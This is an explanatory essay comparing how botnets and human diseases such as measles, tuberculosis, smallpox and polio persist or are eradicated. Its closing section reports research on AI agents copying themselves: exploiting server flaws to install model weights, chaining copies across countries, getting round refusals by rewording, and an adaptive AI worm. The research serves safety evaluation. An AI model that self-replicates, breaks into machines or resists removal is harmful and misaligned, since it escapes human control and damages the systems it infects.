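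The same French police unit worked on Retadup and PlugX, and both worms would delete themselves on command. Jurisdiction probably explains much of the difference in results. One French prosecutor's approval was enough to remove Retadup from computers across Latin America, but each country decided for itself whether to remove PlugX, and most did nothing. Retadup's operators were also still using their botnet, so its machines were in regular contact with a working server when the police took over.

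Removal through the control server also depends on the malware's authors having failed to authenticate commands. Coreflood, Retadup and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the server, but Conficker required its operators' signature.

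## Why do most human pathogens stay endemic?

Retadup disappeared from 850,000 computers because every copy would delete itself on the same command. No such command exists for a human pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease). The immune system clears most infections, often within days or weeks, so a pathogen that persists must offset these losses. Some pathogens reach enough people who have never had them. Others infect the same people repeatedly, lie dormant in a host for decades, or live mainly in animals or water.

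### Measles and missed vaccinations

Measles leaves lifelong immunity, so the virus needs a constant supply of new hosts. Births once provided all of them. Most children are now vaccinated, but too few to stop the virus from spreading. According to Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026), 84% of the world's children received a first dose in 2025 and 77% received a second. Nearly 10 million people caught measles that year.

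Epidemiologists usually put R0 for measles at 12 to 18. The threshold for stopping it is 1 - 1/R0, so 92 to 94% of people have to be immune. Two vaccine doses protect at most about 98% of recipients, so vaccination has to reach roughly 94 to 96% of people, which fits the usual target of 95%.

Measles may often be less infectious than a basic reproduction number of 12 to 18 implies. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) fitted a transmission model to 172 blood surveys from 57 countries that measured the share of each age group with antibodies. Of the resulting estimates, 13% fell between 12 and 18, and 75% were below 12. For surveys since 2001 the typical estimate was about 5, at which 80% immunity would be enough to stop sustained spread.

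Lowering the vaccination target on this evidence would be risky. Six of the R0 estimates were below 1, which would mean that measles couldn't spread even where nobody was immune. These came from places that had nearly eliminated measles, where most antibodies probably came from vaccines and so were weak evidence of how well the virus spreads. But R0 probably does vary a good deal from place to place.

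Measles can spread in communities with low immunity even when the national average is high. The World Health Organization's South-East Asia region has the highest first-dose coverage of any region, 96%, and nearly half of the world's cases. Suppose 98% of a country's people live in communities where 96.5% are immune, and the other 2% live in communities where only 20% are. The national average is 95%, but if people in the second group mostly meet each other and R0 is 15, each case there initially infects about 12 more people.

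### How countries lose elimination

A country can have measles cases and still count as having eliminated the disease, as long as no single strain spreads there for twelve months. Denmark, for example, had 9, 25 and 12 cases in three successive years. Statens Serum Institut's *Elimination of measles in the European Region is under threat* (2026) reports that no chain of infection there lasted more than three generations, even though vaccination coverage was slightly below the target.

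To apply the twelve-month rule for measles, laboratories compare the genes of viruses from different patients. This helps distinguish ongoing spread from repeated reintroduction, which a count of cases can't do. Twelve months is about 26 rounds of infection at two weeks each. If each case caused 0.8 others on average, a chain that began with one imported case would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of lasting that long. Genetic comparison is less reliable when neighbouring countries share a strain, because several imports can then look like one unbroken chain.

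In 2016, the Americas became the first region to eliminate measles. They lost that status in 2018 after an outbreak in Venezuela and regained it in November 2024 (Science News, *Canada just lost its measles elimination status. Is the U.S. next?*). But another outbreak had already begun in Canada that October, and it persisted mainly in under-vaccinated communities (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2025). Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025, and the region lost its status as a result.

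A year later, on 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. In each country, the same lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least twelve months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

Measles used to persist in the United States by reintroduction, with an average of 180 cases a year, most of them linked to travel. The spread now sustains itself, and ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports 5,412 cases for 2026 up to mid-November. Vaccination coverage among kindergarten children had fallen from 95% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92% in 2025–2026. If everyone in the country had the same coverage as those children, and R0 were 15, this drop would raise R from about 1.0 to about 1.5.

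In the WHO European Region, Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan also lost their measles elimination status, based on data for 2024. WHO/Europe's *Six countries have re-established endemic measles transmission based on 2024 reporting* (2026) attributes these losses to persistent gaps in immunity. Worldwide, 92 countries now have verified measles elimination, three fewer than at the end of 2025.

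Countries that lose measles elimination status can regain it. PAHO officials said in November 2026 that Canada had interrupted the outbreak that led to the loss of its status (7 News Belize, *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge*, 2026). Canada had gone 60 days without a new case, but it needs twelve months without transmission (Alberga, *Canada makes progress toward measles-free designation as U.S., Mexico status revoked*, 2026). Until then, an infected traveller could start another outbreak in the same communities.

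Measles is a clear case of ongoing spread. It has no animal reservoir, and the existing vaccine is good enough to eradicate it. To do so, countries would have to keep immunity above the herd immunity threshold in nearly every community worldwide at the same time, until the last chain of infection stopped.

### Coronaviruses and fading immunity

Four coronaviruses cause ordinary colds worldwide, and people catch them repeatedly throughout their lives. In 1990 Callow and colleagues reported giving volunteers at Britain's Common Cold Unit one of these viruses, then exposing them to it again a year later. Two thirds of those infected the first time were infected again, but none of them developed a cold. Protection against infection had faded much faster than protection against illness.

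A pathogen that can return to its old hosts depends much less on births. Let w be the rate at which immune people become susceptible again, and g the recovery rate, as before. If we ignore births and deaths, the infected share of the population settles at

y = (1 - 1/R0) × w/(w + g)

Suppose R0 is 3 and an infection lasts a week. If immunity lasts 75 years on average, about 170 people in a population of one million are infected at any moment. If immunity lasts one year, about 12,600 are. Chance could plausibly eliminate the disease when 170 people are infected, but is very unlikely to when 12,600 are.

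SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, also changes quickly, so antibodies against one variant work less well against the next. In *Projecting the SARS-CoV-2 transition from pandemicity to endemicity*, Cohen, Spiro and Viboud (2022) drew on influenza, dengue and the seasonal coronaviruses to work out how often the virus might return and whom it would affect.

The best-known forecast, *Immunological characteristics govern the transition of COVID-19 to endemicity* (Lavine, Bjornstad and Antia, 2021), appeared in January 2021, when vaccination had barely begun. It assumed that immunity to the new virus would resemble immunity to related coronaviruses. In the model, nearly all adults eventually have some protection from earlier infections or vaccines, so first infections happen mostly in young children, who rarely become seriously ill from this virus. Adults keep catching it, but mildly,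 and COVID-19 ends up no more dangerous than a common cold. This happens sooner if the virus spreads faster, and later if protection against infection lasts longer.

The forecast was right that the virus would become endemic and that first infections would shift to childhood. By the end of 2022, antibody surveys showed that more than nine in ten American children had already been infected, so most first infections since then must have been in babies and toddlers. COVID-19 also became far less deadly, and in 2024 it dropped out of the ten leading causes of death in the United States for the first time since the pandemic began.

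COVID-19 had not become as mild as a common cold by 2025. It killed tens of thousands of Americans in the year to September 2025, most of them elderly. Nearly all of these people must have had some immunity already, which suggests that protection against severe illness weakens with age or wears off more than the model by Lavine and colleagues assumed. Lavine and colleagues could still be right in the long run. People who first caught the virus as small children in 2022 won't reach 70 until about 2090, and their protection at that age may be better than that of today's elderly.

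*Antigenic evolution will lead to new SARS-CoV-2 variants with unpredictable severity* (Markov, Katzourakis and Stilianakis, March 2022) warned against expecting the virus to become steadily milder. The paper considered it a coincidence that the Omicron variant, then dominant, was milder than its predecessors, and said later variants might escape immunity and be more severe. Later variants did escape immunity repeatedly, but none through 2025 was clearly more severe. That doesn't refute the argument, which predicted only that severity could rise or fall.

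Like measles, these viruses persist through ongoing spread, but existing vaccines can't stop it. At an R0 of 3, two thirds of people would have to be immune to infection at all times. If that immunity lasted a year, health services would have to renew it in about two thirds of humanity every year, and faster than the virus changed. A vaccine that blocked infection by any variant for decades might make eradication conceivable. Even then, SARS-CoV-2 might survive in animals, since it has spread widely among North American deer.

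### The dispute over the word "endemic"

In January 2022, while Omicron was causing record numbers of infections, some politicians began to describe COVID-19 as becoming endemic. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, suggested monitoring it more like flu. Aris Katzourakis, who studies the evolution of viruses at Oxford, objected in *Nature* that such talk encouraged "a misplaced complacency". He pointed out that a disease can be both endemic and deadly, as malaria and tuberculosis are.

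Katzourakis was right that the word "endemic" implies nothing about severity. His definition of an endemic infection, one whose overall rates are static, holds only if the rates are averaged over several years. Before vaccination, measles was endemic in England and caused a large epidemic about every second year. COVID-19 has tended to come in waves too, often one in summer and another in winter.

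Michaelis and Wass go further in *It does not matter whether COVID-19 is pandemic or endemic*, arguing that endemic diseases often kill more people than epidemics do and can require the same restrictions, so the label should make no difference to policy. That conclusion seems too strong. If an infection is endemic, closing schools for three months lowers the number of cases only until the schools reopen, as in the first section's example of a clean-up campaign against ongoing spread. A closure may still be worthwhile to keep hospitals from filling up or to gain time for a vaccine. But lasting benefits have to come from measures people can keep up indefinitely, such as regular vaccination or better ventilation.

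Measles also shows that a disease can keep spreading while killing far fewer people. In 2025 it killed 72,000 people, 91% fewer than in 2000, according to WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026). Yet the virus was spreading again in countries that had been free of it.

### Infections that lie dormant

Chickenpox leaves lasting immunity, as measles does, but it can persist even in small communities because the virus lies dormant in nerve cells. In about a third of people, the virus eventually reactivates and causes shingles, a painful rash. Fluid from the blisters can give chickenpox to anyone who hasn't had it.

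Suppose a chickenpox epidemic has just infected every child in an isolated village of 1,000 people. Measles would be gone within weeks, but the chickenpox virus stays in the body and can reactivate years later as shingles. At a typical rate of three cases of shingles per 1,000 people a year, the village has only about a 5% chance of going a year without one. Meanwhile, 20 children are born each year. If R0 is 10, chickenpox can spread again once a tenth of the village is susceptible, which takes about five years. By then there have been around 15 cases of shingles, and the next one can start a new epidemic.

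Dormant infections can restart transmission after it has stopped. To eradicate chickenpox, countries would have to keep vaccinating children until the last person carrying the dormant virus had died, perhaps 80 or 90 years after the last case. The current vaccine makes eradication harder because it contains a weakened live virus that can also lie dormant and occasionally cause shingles.

Tuberculosis is a much larger problem of the same kind, with about 10.7 million people falling ill in 2024. The World Health Organization estimates that about a quarter of humanity has been infected at some time, but only 5 to 10% of infected people ever become ill. Most who become ill do so within a couple of years, but it can take far longer. Danish researchers matched the bacteria from one patient to a strain that his father had carried 33 years earlier.

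Rein Houben and Peter Dodd estimated in 2016 that even if nobody had caught tuberculosis after 2014, dormant infections would still cause about 8 cases per 100,000 people in 2050, or some 800,000 worldwide. The usual tests detect only an immune reaction, and Marcel Behr and colleagues have since argued that most people who test positive no longer carry live bacteria. If so, far fewer people need treatment than the quarter of humanity estimated to be infected. But there wouldn't necessarily be fewer future cases, since Houben and Dodd based their estimate on how often people who test positive become ill.

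To end tuberculosis, health services would have to stop its spread and either treat dormant infections or wait most of a lifetime for them to disappear. Drugs can clear a dormant infection, but treatment takes one to nine months and has to reach people who feel well and so have little reason to seek it. Owners of computers infected with Conficker had equally little reason to act.

Typhoid shows how a few long-lasting infections can keep a disease spreading. Most patients clear the bacteria within weeks, but up to about 5% carry them for more than a year, usually in the gallbladder and often without symptoms. The most famous carrier, Mary Mallon, infected around fifty people while working as a cook in and near New York in the early 1900s. Suppose an ordinary patient infects 0.8 others while ill, and 3% of patients become carriers who each infect ten more people over the following years. The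 carriers add 0.3 to the average, which raises R from 0.8, at which the outbreak would die out, to 1.1.

Clean water and sewers make it much harder for patients and carriers to infect others, so they can end this kind of ongoing spread even if nobody finds the carriers. The carriers then become remnants, whose number falls as they recover or die. Many rich countries got rid of local typhoid in roughly this way.

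### Animals and water

Many human pathogens can persist without infecting people. In a 2001 survey, Taylor, Latham and Woolhouse counted 1,415 species that cause disease in humans and found that 61% of them can pass between animals and people. Many of those, though not all, depend on an animal reservoir, and this is probably the main reason most human pathogens can't be eradicated.

Plague bacteria live in wild rodents and their fleas. Ships brought plague to San Francisco in 1900, and it spread from the city's rats to ground squirrels nearby. Health officers could kill rats in the ports, but they could not clear wild rodents from half a continent. Plague is now endemic among rodents across the western United States, and about seven Americans a year catch it. They very rarely pass it on, so the disease persists in people almost entirely by reintroduction from animals. It would end only if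 the bacteria died out in the rodents. Flea control and antibiotics can keep human cases rare, but they have to continue for as long as rodents carry the bacteria.

Yellow fever can be worse, because it sometimes spreads well among people too. In the forests of Africa and South America, mosquitoes carry the virus between monkeys. Between late 2016 and mid-2018, more than 2,000 people in Brazil caught it, mostly from forest mosquitoes. If even one infected person travels to a city with the right kind of mosquito, the insects can spread the virus from person to person, as happened in Luanda, Angola, in 2016. The resulting epidemic no longer depends on the forest.

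In the early twentieth century, the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate yellow fever by attacking city mosquitoes. It cleared the disease from many cities, but in the 1930s its researchers realised that the virus also lived in forest monkeys. One dose of vaccine usually protects a person for life, but vaccinating people doesn't remove the virus from the monkeys, so every new generation there needs the vaccine.

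Cholera bacteria can live in brackish water, often attached to plankton, but it's hard to tell how much human disease comes from there. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 820,000 people fell ill. The last confirmed case of that outbreak was in early 2019. In October 2022 the disease returned, and genetic tests linked it to the 2010 strain. The bacteria may have survived in rivers and coastal water and infected people again from that reservoir, or they may have kept spreading through mild infections that nobody tested. In either case, cholera would have seemed eliminated during the more than three years without a confirmed case.

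Clean drinking water and working sewers help in both cases. A strain of cholera has lived along the Gulf Coast of the United States since at least 1973, and people occasionally catch it from undercooked seafood. They almost never pass it on, because their waste doesn't get into anyone's drinking water. But the bacteria are still in the sea, so the sewers and treatment plants have to keep working.

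## Why was smallpox eradicated when other targets were not?

Smallpox had no reservoir like those that sustain plague, tuberculosis and cholera. The virus lived only in people, and survivors did not remain carriers. Even so, it persisted for 181 years after Edward Jenner first tested a vaccine in 1796.

By the 1950s vaccination had ended the local spread of smallpox in industrialised countries, but travellers kept bringing it back. Elsewhere, 10 to 15 million people still caught it in 1967, and 1.5 to 2 million of them died. These estimates come from *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign against smallpox. Frank Fenner and colleagues, several of whom had run the campaign, wrote the history for the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1988.

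### From vaccinating everyone to finding every case

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, agreed a year later. But it provided little money, and until 1966 WHO had at most six medical officers working on smallpox. That year the Assembly narrowly approved $2.4 million a year and set a target of ten years. WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) recounts that he wanted an American to lead it so that the Americans would get the blame. The job went to Donald Henderson of the CDC.

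WHO first recommended vaccinating at least 80% of people in every affected country, and later everyone. A method that needed less vaccine came partly from eastern Nigeria. J. M. Lane, an American epidemiologist, describes how William Foege found a large epidemic there in early 1967 and didn't have enough vaccine for everyone, so the team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them.

This worked because smallpox developed and spread slowly. People usually fell ill 10 to 12 days after infection and rarely passed the virus on before then. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) reports that vaccination within three days of exposure generally still protected people. In West African family compounds, six to eight weeks often passed between the first case and the last, so a team that arrived late could still vaccinate people before the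 virus reached them.

Vaccinating in advance made containment easier. Suppose R0 is 5, 60% of people are already immune, and containment prevents 60% of the infections each case would otherwise cause. Then R is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. Either measure alone would leave R at 2.

Seventeen of the 21 countries in the West and Central African programme got rid of smallpox within two years, although some were among the poorest in the world. By September 1973 the disease was endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

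In India, many health workers suppressed reports of cases, and nearly a fifth of outbreaks began with a case from another state. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, describes how staff began searching village by village in 1973. The first search found more than 10,000 cases, far more than anyone expected. Supervisors reported that their staff had visited 90% of villages, but independent teams found the figure was less than half. From then on, separate teams rechecked a sample of places after every search.

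Eventually more than 120,000 people took part in each Indian search. They went from house to house with a picture of the rash and offered a reward for reporting a case. At first, health workers who found an outbreak often had to contain it as well, so finding one added to their work. The programme therefore gave the two jobs to different people.

Containment teams listed every resident of an infected village before they started vaccinating, which made it harder for people to hide. They nailed shut all but one door of the patient's house and hired four guards, who vaccinated every visitor. If a supervisor found the house unguarded, all four lost their pay. In 1974, 25 to 30% of Indian outbreaks were still producing new cases more than 20 days after containment began, compared with 5% in 1975.

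South Asia was free of smallpox by the end of 1975. Health workers contained Ethiopia's last outbreak in August 1976, but war and refugee movements had already spread the virus to Somalia. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital cook in Somalia, who developed the rash on 26 October 1977 and recovered.

### Birmingham, the declaration and the bill

The last smallpox outbreak came from a laboratory. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Health officials monitored about 290 contacts, and nobody else developed smallpox.

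The official inquiry, led by Shooter, could not establish how the virus had reached Parker, and the route remains unexplained. A court later dismissed a case against the university. The outbreak alarmed governments, and the number of laboratories keeping the virus fell from 13 to 7 within a year.

Meanwhile, international commissions were visiting 63 countries to check that no cases remained. On 8 May 1980 WHO declared smallpox eradicated.

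The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967, and the affected countries paid two thirds of that. The United States had spent $150 million in 1968 on protecting itself from smallpox. By one estimate from 1985, it was saving as much as its entire contribution to the campaign every 26 days.

### What the virus allowed

Researchers looked hard for an animal host for smallpox, especially among monkeys, and found none. The related monkeypox virus infected people, but at the time it didn't spread well enough among them to last.

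Smallpox was also easy to see. The rash was thickest on the face, hands and feet, so villagers who couldn't read could recognise it from a picture. A few people had infections without symptoms, but they did not pass the virus on. Nobody carried the virus for years, so it could persist only by continuing to spread.

Smallpox spread less easily than measles. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America, cites estimates that each case infected 3.5 to 6.9 people, but warns against relying on any single figure because outbreaks differed so much. If these are values of R0, between 71% and 86% of people had to be immune to stop the spread, compared with 93% for measles at an R0 of 15.

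Smallpox survivors almost never caught the disease again, and one successful vaccination gave strong protection for at least 10 to 20 years. Vaccinators therefore had to reach most people only once, whereas spraying against malaria has to be repeated for as long as the mosquitoes remain.

The freeze-dried vaccine withstood tropical heat, and vaccinating someone in a poor country cost about ten US cents. In the late 1960s, vaccinators began using a forked needle that held just enough vaccine between its prongs. Almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes. *Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the African campaign, reports success rates above 95%. The vaccine also left a scar, so supervisors could check who had received it.

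The campaign also had support from both sides of the Cold War. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine, and the United States contributed money and staff. Cohen credits this backing with helping the programme survive inside WHO, where other departments competed for the same funds. Both countries had an interest in eradication because they had to keep vaccinating their own people as long as smallpox existed anywhere.

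### What organisation added

The smallpox virus was as vulnerable in 1960 as in 1970, and a heat-stable vaccine already existed. The main changes from 1967 were in funding, staffing, vaccine quality checks and, gradually, strategy. Smallpox had survived a century and a half of uncoordinated vaccination but disappeared within eleven years of these changes. This is fairly strong evidence that favourable biology was not enough.

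Even so, smallpox eradication came close to failing. *Lessons and Benefits* says success was "by no means a certainty" even in the final months, and that luck and politics decided the outcome in several countries. Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the virus back after the war of independence. Iran, Iraq and Somalia concealed outbreaks, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. In most countries, governments and donors began to lose interest after five or six years.

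People who ran a successful campaign may overstate how close it came to failing. By 1977 smallpox survived in only one corner of Africa, and a setback there would probably have delayed eradication rather than prevented it. But a long delay could have been disastrous, because HIV spread through eastern Africa in the 1980s and the smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can kill people with weakened immune systems.

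### The same conditions elsewhere

The table compares smallpox with five other targets. Six cases are too few for a statistical test, but they show which conditions a campaign can succeed without.

| Target | Other hosts | Unnoticed infections | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | None | Few, and not infectious | One dose, lasting many years | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest (cattle) | Wild animals, but not for long | Few | One dose, lasting for life | Eradicated |
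| SARS | Bats and other animals | Few | No vaccine; isolation of patients | Human spread stopped in 2003 |
| Malaria | Mosquitoes, which carry it between people | Many | Repeated spraying and drugs | Eliminated in some countries |
| Polio | None | Nearly all | Several doses of a vaccine that can itself cause outbreaks | Two of three wild types eradicated |
| Guinea worm | Dogs and other animals | All, for about a year | No vaccine; safe water | Very rare in people, less so in animals |

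Rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, is the only other disease people have eradicated. International agencies declared it gone in 2011, ten years after the last known outbreak. Buffalo and other wild animals also caught rinderpest, but the virus died out among them once enough cattle were immune. A second host therefore rules out eradication only if it can sustain the infection by itself.

In the 1960s and 1970s, African countries vaccinated cattle against rinderpest until the disease had almost vanished. But vaccination stopped too early, and in the early 1980s rinderpest spread across the continent again. The campaign that finally succeeded used a more heat-stable vaccine and trained local people to give it in places that government vets could not reach.

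SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. There was no vaccine, but patients seldom infected anyone before they had symptoms and were most infectious in their second week of illness, so hospitals could isolate most of them in time. By July 2003 the virus had stopped spreading among people. It was not eradicated, since bats carry closely related viruses. Over the following year a few people caught SARS from animals or in laboratories, but these outbreaks soon ended.

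The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS virus, but people often pass it on before they feel ill or without ever feeling ill. Isolating patients slowed it in 2020 but did not stop it worldwide. The comparison suggests that being able to see who is infected matters more than having a vaccine, at least while an outbreak is small.

### Malaria and the cost of failing

WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with insecticides such as DDT, which killed mosquitoes that rested there after biting. Malaria disappeared from much of Europe and from parts of Asia and the Americas, but WHO never seriously attempted eradication in most of tropical Africa, where the disease was worst.

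The insecticide sprayed in houses to control malaria wore off within months, so teams had to keep returning to every house. Mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides, and malaria parasites to the drugs. Immunity is partial, and many infected people feel well enough not to seek treatment. Sri Lanka had fewer than 20 cases in 1963 and cut back its spraying. By the end of the decade, an epidemic there had caused more than half a million cases.

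The malaria campaign was also poorly designed to handle unexpected problems. It prescribed the same organisation everywhere and largely abandoned research, on the assumption that the tools were good enough. The smallpox programme, by contrast, deliberately let each country adapt its methods. Better management might well have kept malaria down in more places, but it probably could not have eradicated the disease with insecticides that stopped working.

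In 1969 the World Health Assembly "re-examined" the goal of eradicating malaria, in the phrase Cohen quotes. The failure to eradicate it made some donors refuse to fund further eradication efforts, which hurt the smallpox campaign throughout the 1970s. A failed attempt can therefore harm other campaigns, even if it saves many lives while it lasts.

### Polio, where most infections are invisible

When the campaign against polio began in 1988, the disease was paralysing about 350,000 people a year. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have since been eradicated. The third remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together had 52 cases in 2025 (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*).

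The number will almost certainly be higher in 2026. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Pakistan had 10 cases by late November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026), which brings the total for the two countries to at least 52, based on an Afghan count that was already a month old.

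Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan has had far fewer polio cases this year than Afghanistan. In 2024 the Taliban also stopped vaccinators from going house to house. Parents had to bring their children to mosques and other sites, and vaccinators reach fewer children that way.

Only about one infection in 200 with the remaining type of poliovirus causes paralysis, so 52 cases imply roughly 10,000 infections. A chain of 100 infections has about a 60% chance of paralysing nobody. Health workers therefore can't find nearly every infection and vaccinate around it, as they did with smallpox, so they test sewage for the virus and vaccinate whole populations. Pakistan's next campaign, in December 2026, is due to cover more than 45 million children.

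The oral polio vaccine is cheap and easy to give, but it needs refrigeration and several doses. It also contains live, weakened virus that can spread from child to child. If many children are unvaccinated, this virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. In 2016 health services worldwide removed type 2 virus from the oral vaccine because wild type 2 was gone. But vaccine-derived type 2 was still spreading in some places, and children born after the change had little immunity to it. In 2020 vaccine-derived type 2 paralysed more than 1,000 people.

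To eradicate polio, all countries will have to stop using the live vaccine, because it can start outbreaks. The injected vaccine can't, but it is less effective at preventing infection in the gut, from which the virus spreads. Smallpox vaccination did not pose this problem, because the vaccine virus very rarely passed from one person to another.

### Guinea worm and the dogs

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister. If the infected person cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae into the water.

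No vaccine or drug exists for Guinea worm disease, but cloth filters and keeping patients out of ponds have greatly reduced cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) gives a provisional count of 10 for 2025, with four each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. One round of infection takes about a year, so the decline took 39 rounds, with each case leading to an average of 0.72 new cases in the next round.

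Guinea worm also infects animals, mostly dogs. In 2025 six countries reported 683 infected animals, slightly more than the year before. Chad, which used to have the most, cut infections in domestic animals by 47%, but Cameroon reported 445 infected animals. WHO had certified Cameroon free of Guinea worm in 2007, based on human cases.

*Lessons and Benefits* assessed polio and Guinea worm in 1988, when their campaigns were just starting. It correctly identified polio's hidden infections and fragile vaccine as serious problems. It predicted that the main difficulty with Guinea worm would be getting donors and governments interested, and did not mention dogs. Researchers recognised widespread infection in Chad's dogs only in 2012, when few human cases were left. A reservoir can be hard to notice while people are still infecting one another in large numbers.

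Infection in dogs doesn't necessarily make eradication impossible, because villagers can tie up infected dogs and bury fish waste so that dogs don't eat it. But the campaign now has to change how people look after animals as well as how they drink.

### What eradication did not remove

Two laboratories, one in Atlanta in the United States and the other in Koltsovo in Russia, still officially hold variola, the virus that causes smallpox. According to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, the World Health Assembly resolved in 1996 that these stocks should be destroyed in 1999. It has repeatedly postponed their destruction since then.

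Supporters of destruction point out that the virus has escaped from laboratories before, as in Birmingham. Opponents want to keep it for developing drugs and vaccines, and doubt that anyone could verify that no other stocks exist. That doubt has some basis, since in 2014 staff at a US government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of variola that had been there for decades.

Destroying every vial would no longer make smallpox extinct in Dowdle's sense. In 2018 Canadian researchers published the synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, which showed that such a virus can be rebuilt from its genetic sequence. Sequence data is therefore a possible reservoir too, and it can't be confined to two guarded sites the way frozen samples can.

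A return of smallpox would be more dangerous now than in 1977. Countries had stopped routine vaccination by the 1980s, so most people alive today have no immunity. The old vaccine also protected against mpox (formerly monkeypox), which has spread from person to person in many countries since 2022. Several governments keep stocks of smallpox vaccine in case the virus returns.

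## How close are AI systems to sustaining copies of themselves?

For AI agents to persist by spreading, as smallpox did, each copy would have to make at least one other copy, on average, before somebody removed it. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams showed that agents can make working copies of themselves on machines set up for the purpose. Hardly anyone has tested whether those copies would last while defenders tried to remove them.

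A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, often many gigabytes), a program that runs the model, and software that lets it act on a computer. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so an agent that uses one of these models can't normally copy it. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

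### Copying on request

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. They gave each system access to a second, simulated computer and told it to copy itself there, without explaining how. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy ran independently of the original and answered requests.

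Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once in ten attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) succeeded once, and one with 123 billion succeeded seven times. These rates are rough, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, but even a single success showed that the task was possible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models and judged the risk of self-replication to be minimal.

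*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separately tests the skills needed to sustain copies: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the same model met it for 9 groups.

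The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running. AISI argued that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate in the real world, but it didn't claim that a model that can do them all could. Scores have since risen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as cited by Air and colleagues, put measured replication ability at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

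### Breaking in first

Pan and colleagues gave their agents access to the target machine, whereas Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research made agents break in. The Palisade researchers set up servers that each ran a website with one fairly easy flaw. The agent knew the server's address but had to find the flaw, use it to gain control of the machine, and install a working model there.

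| Model in control of the agent | Model it installed | Success, all runs | Success, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Same | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Same | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Same | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Same | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 7% | 19% |
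| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 27% | 33% |

The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. But Claude Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen3.5 rather than a copy of itself. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model that is much worse at this task, so those copies would have succeeded less often. The results for the Qwen models are more relevant to persistence, because those models installed themselves and their copies could attempt the same task.

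Air and colleagues started copies of the larger Qwen model and set them to attack new targets. Excluding refusals, 9% of attempts produced a working copy in the second round and 6% in the third. All the copies had the same weights, so they had not lost any ability. The decline more likely came from the different targets and from trouble transferring and starting the model.

The success rate in the third round was about 1% if we count refusals. Air and colleagues point out that rewording the request or retraining the model can get around a refusal, and a criminal could do either before releasing an agent. But if a copy refuses later, when nobody is there to reword its instructions, that line of copies ends.

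In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India. It found a different flaw at each step, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

Slammer and the original WannaCry each relied on flaws that a patch could close. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, built it using an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). Infected machines without a GPU sent their reasoning tasks to infected machines that had one.

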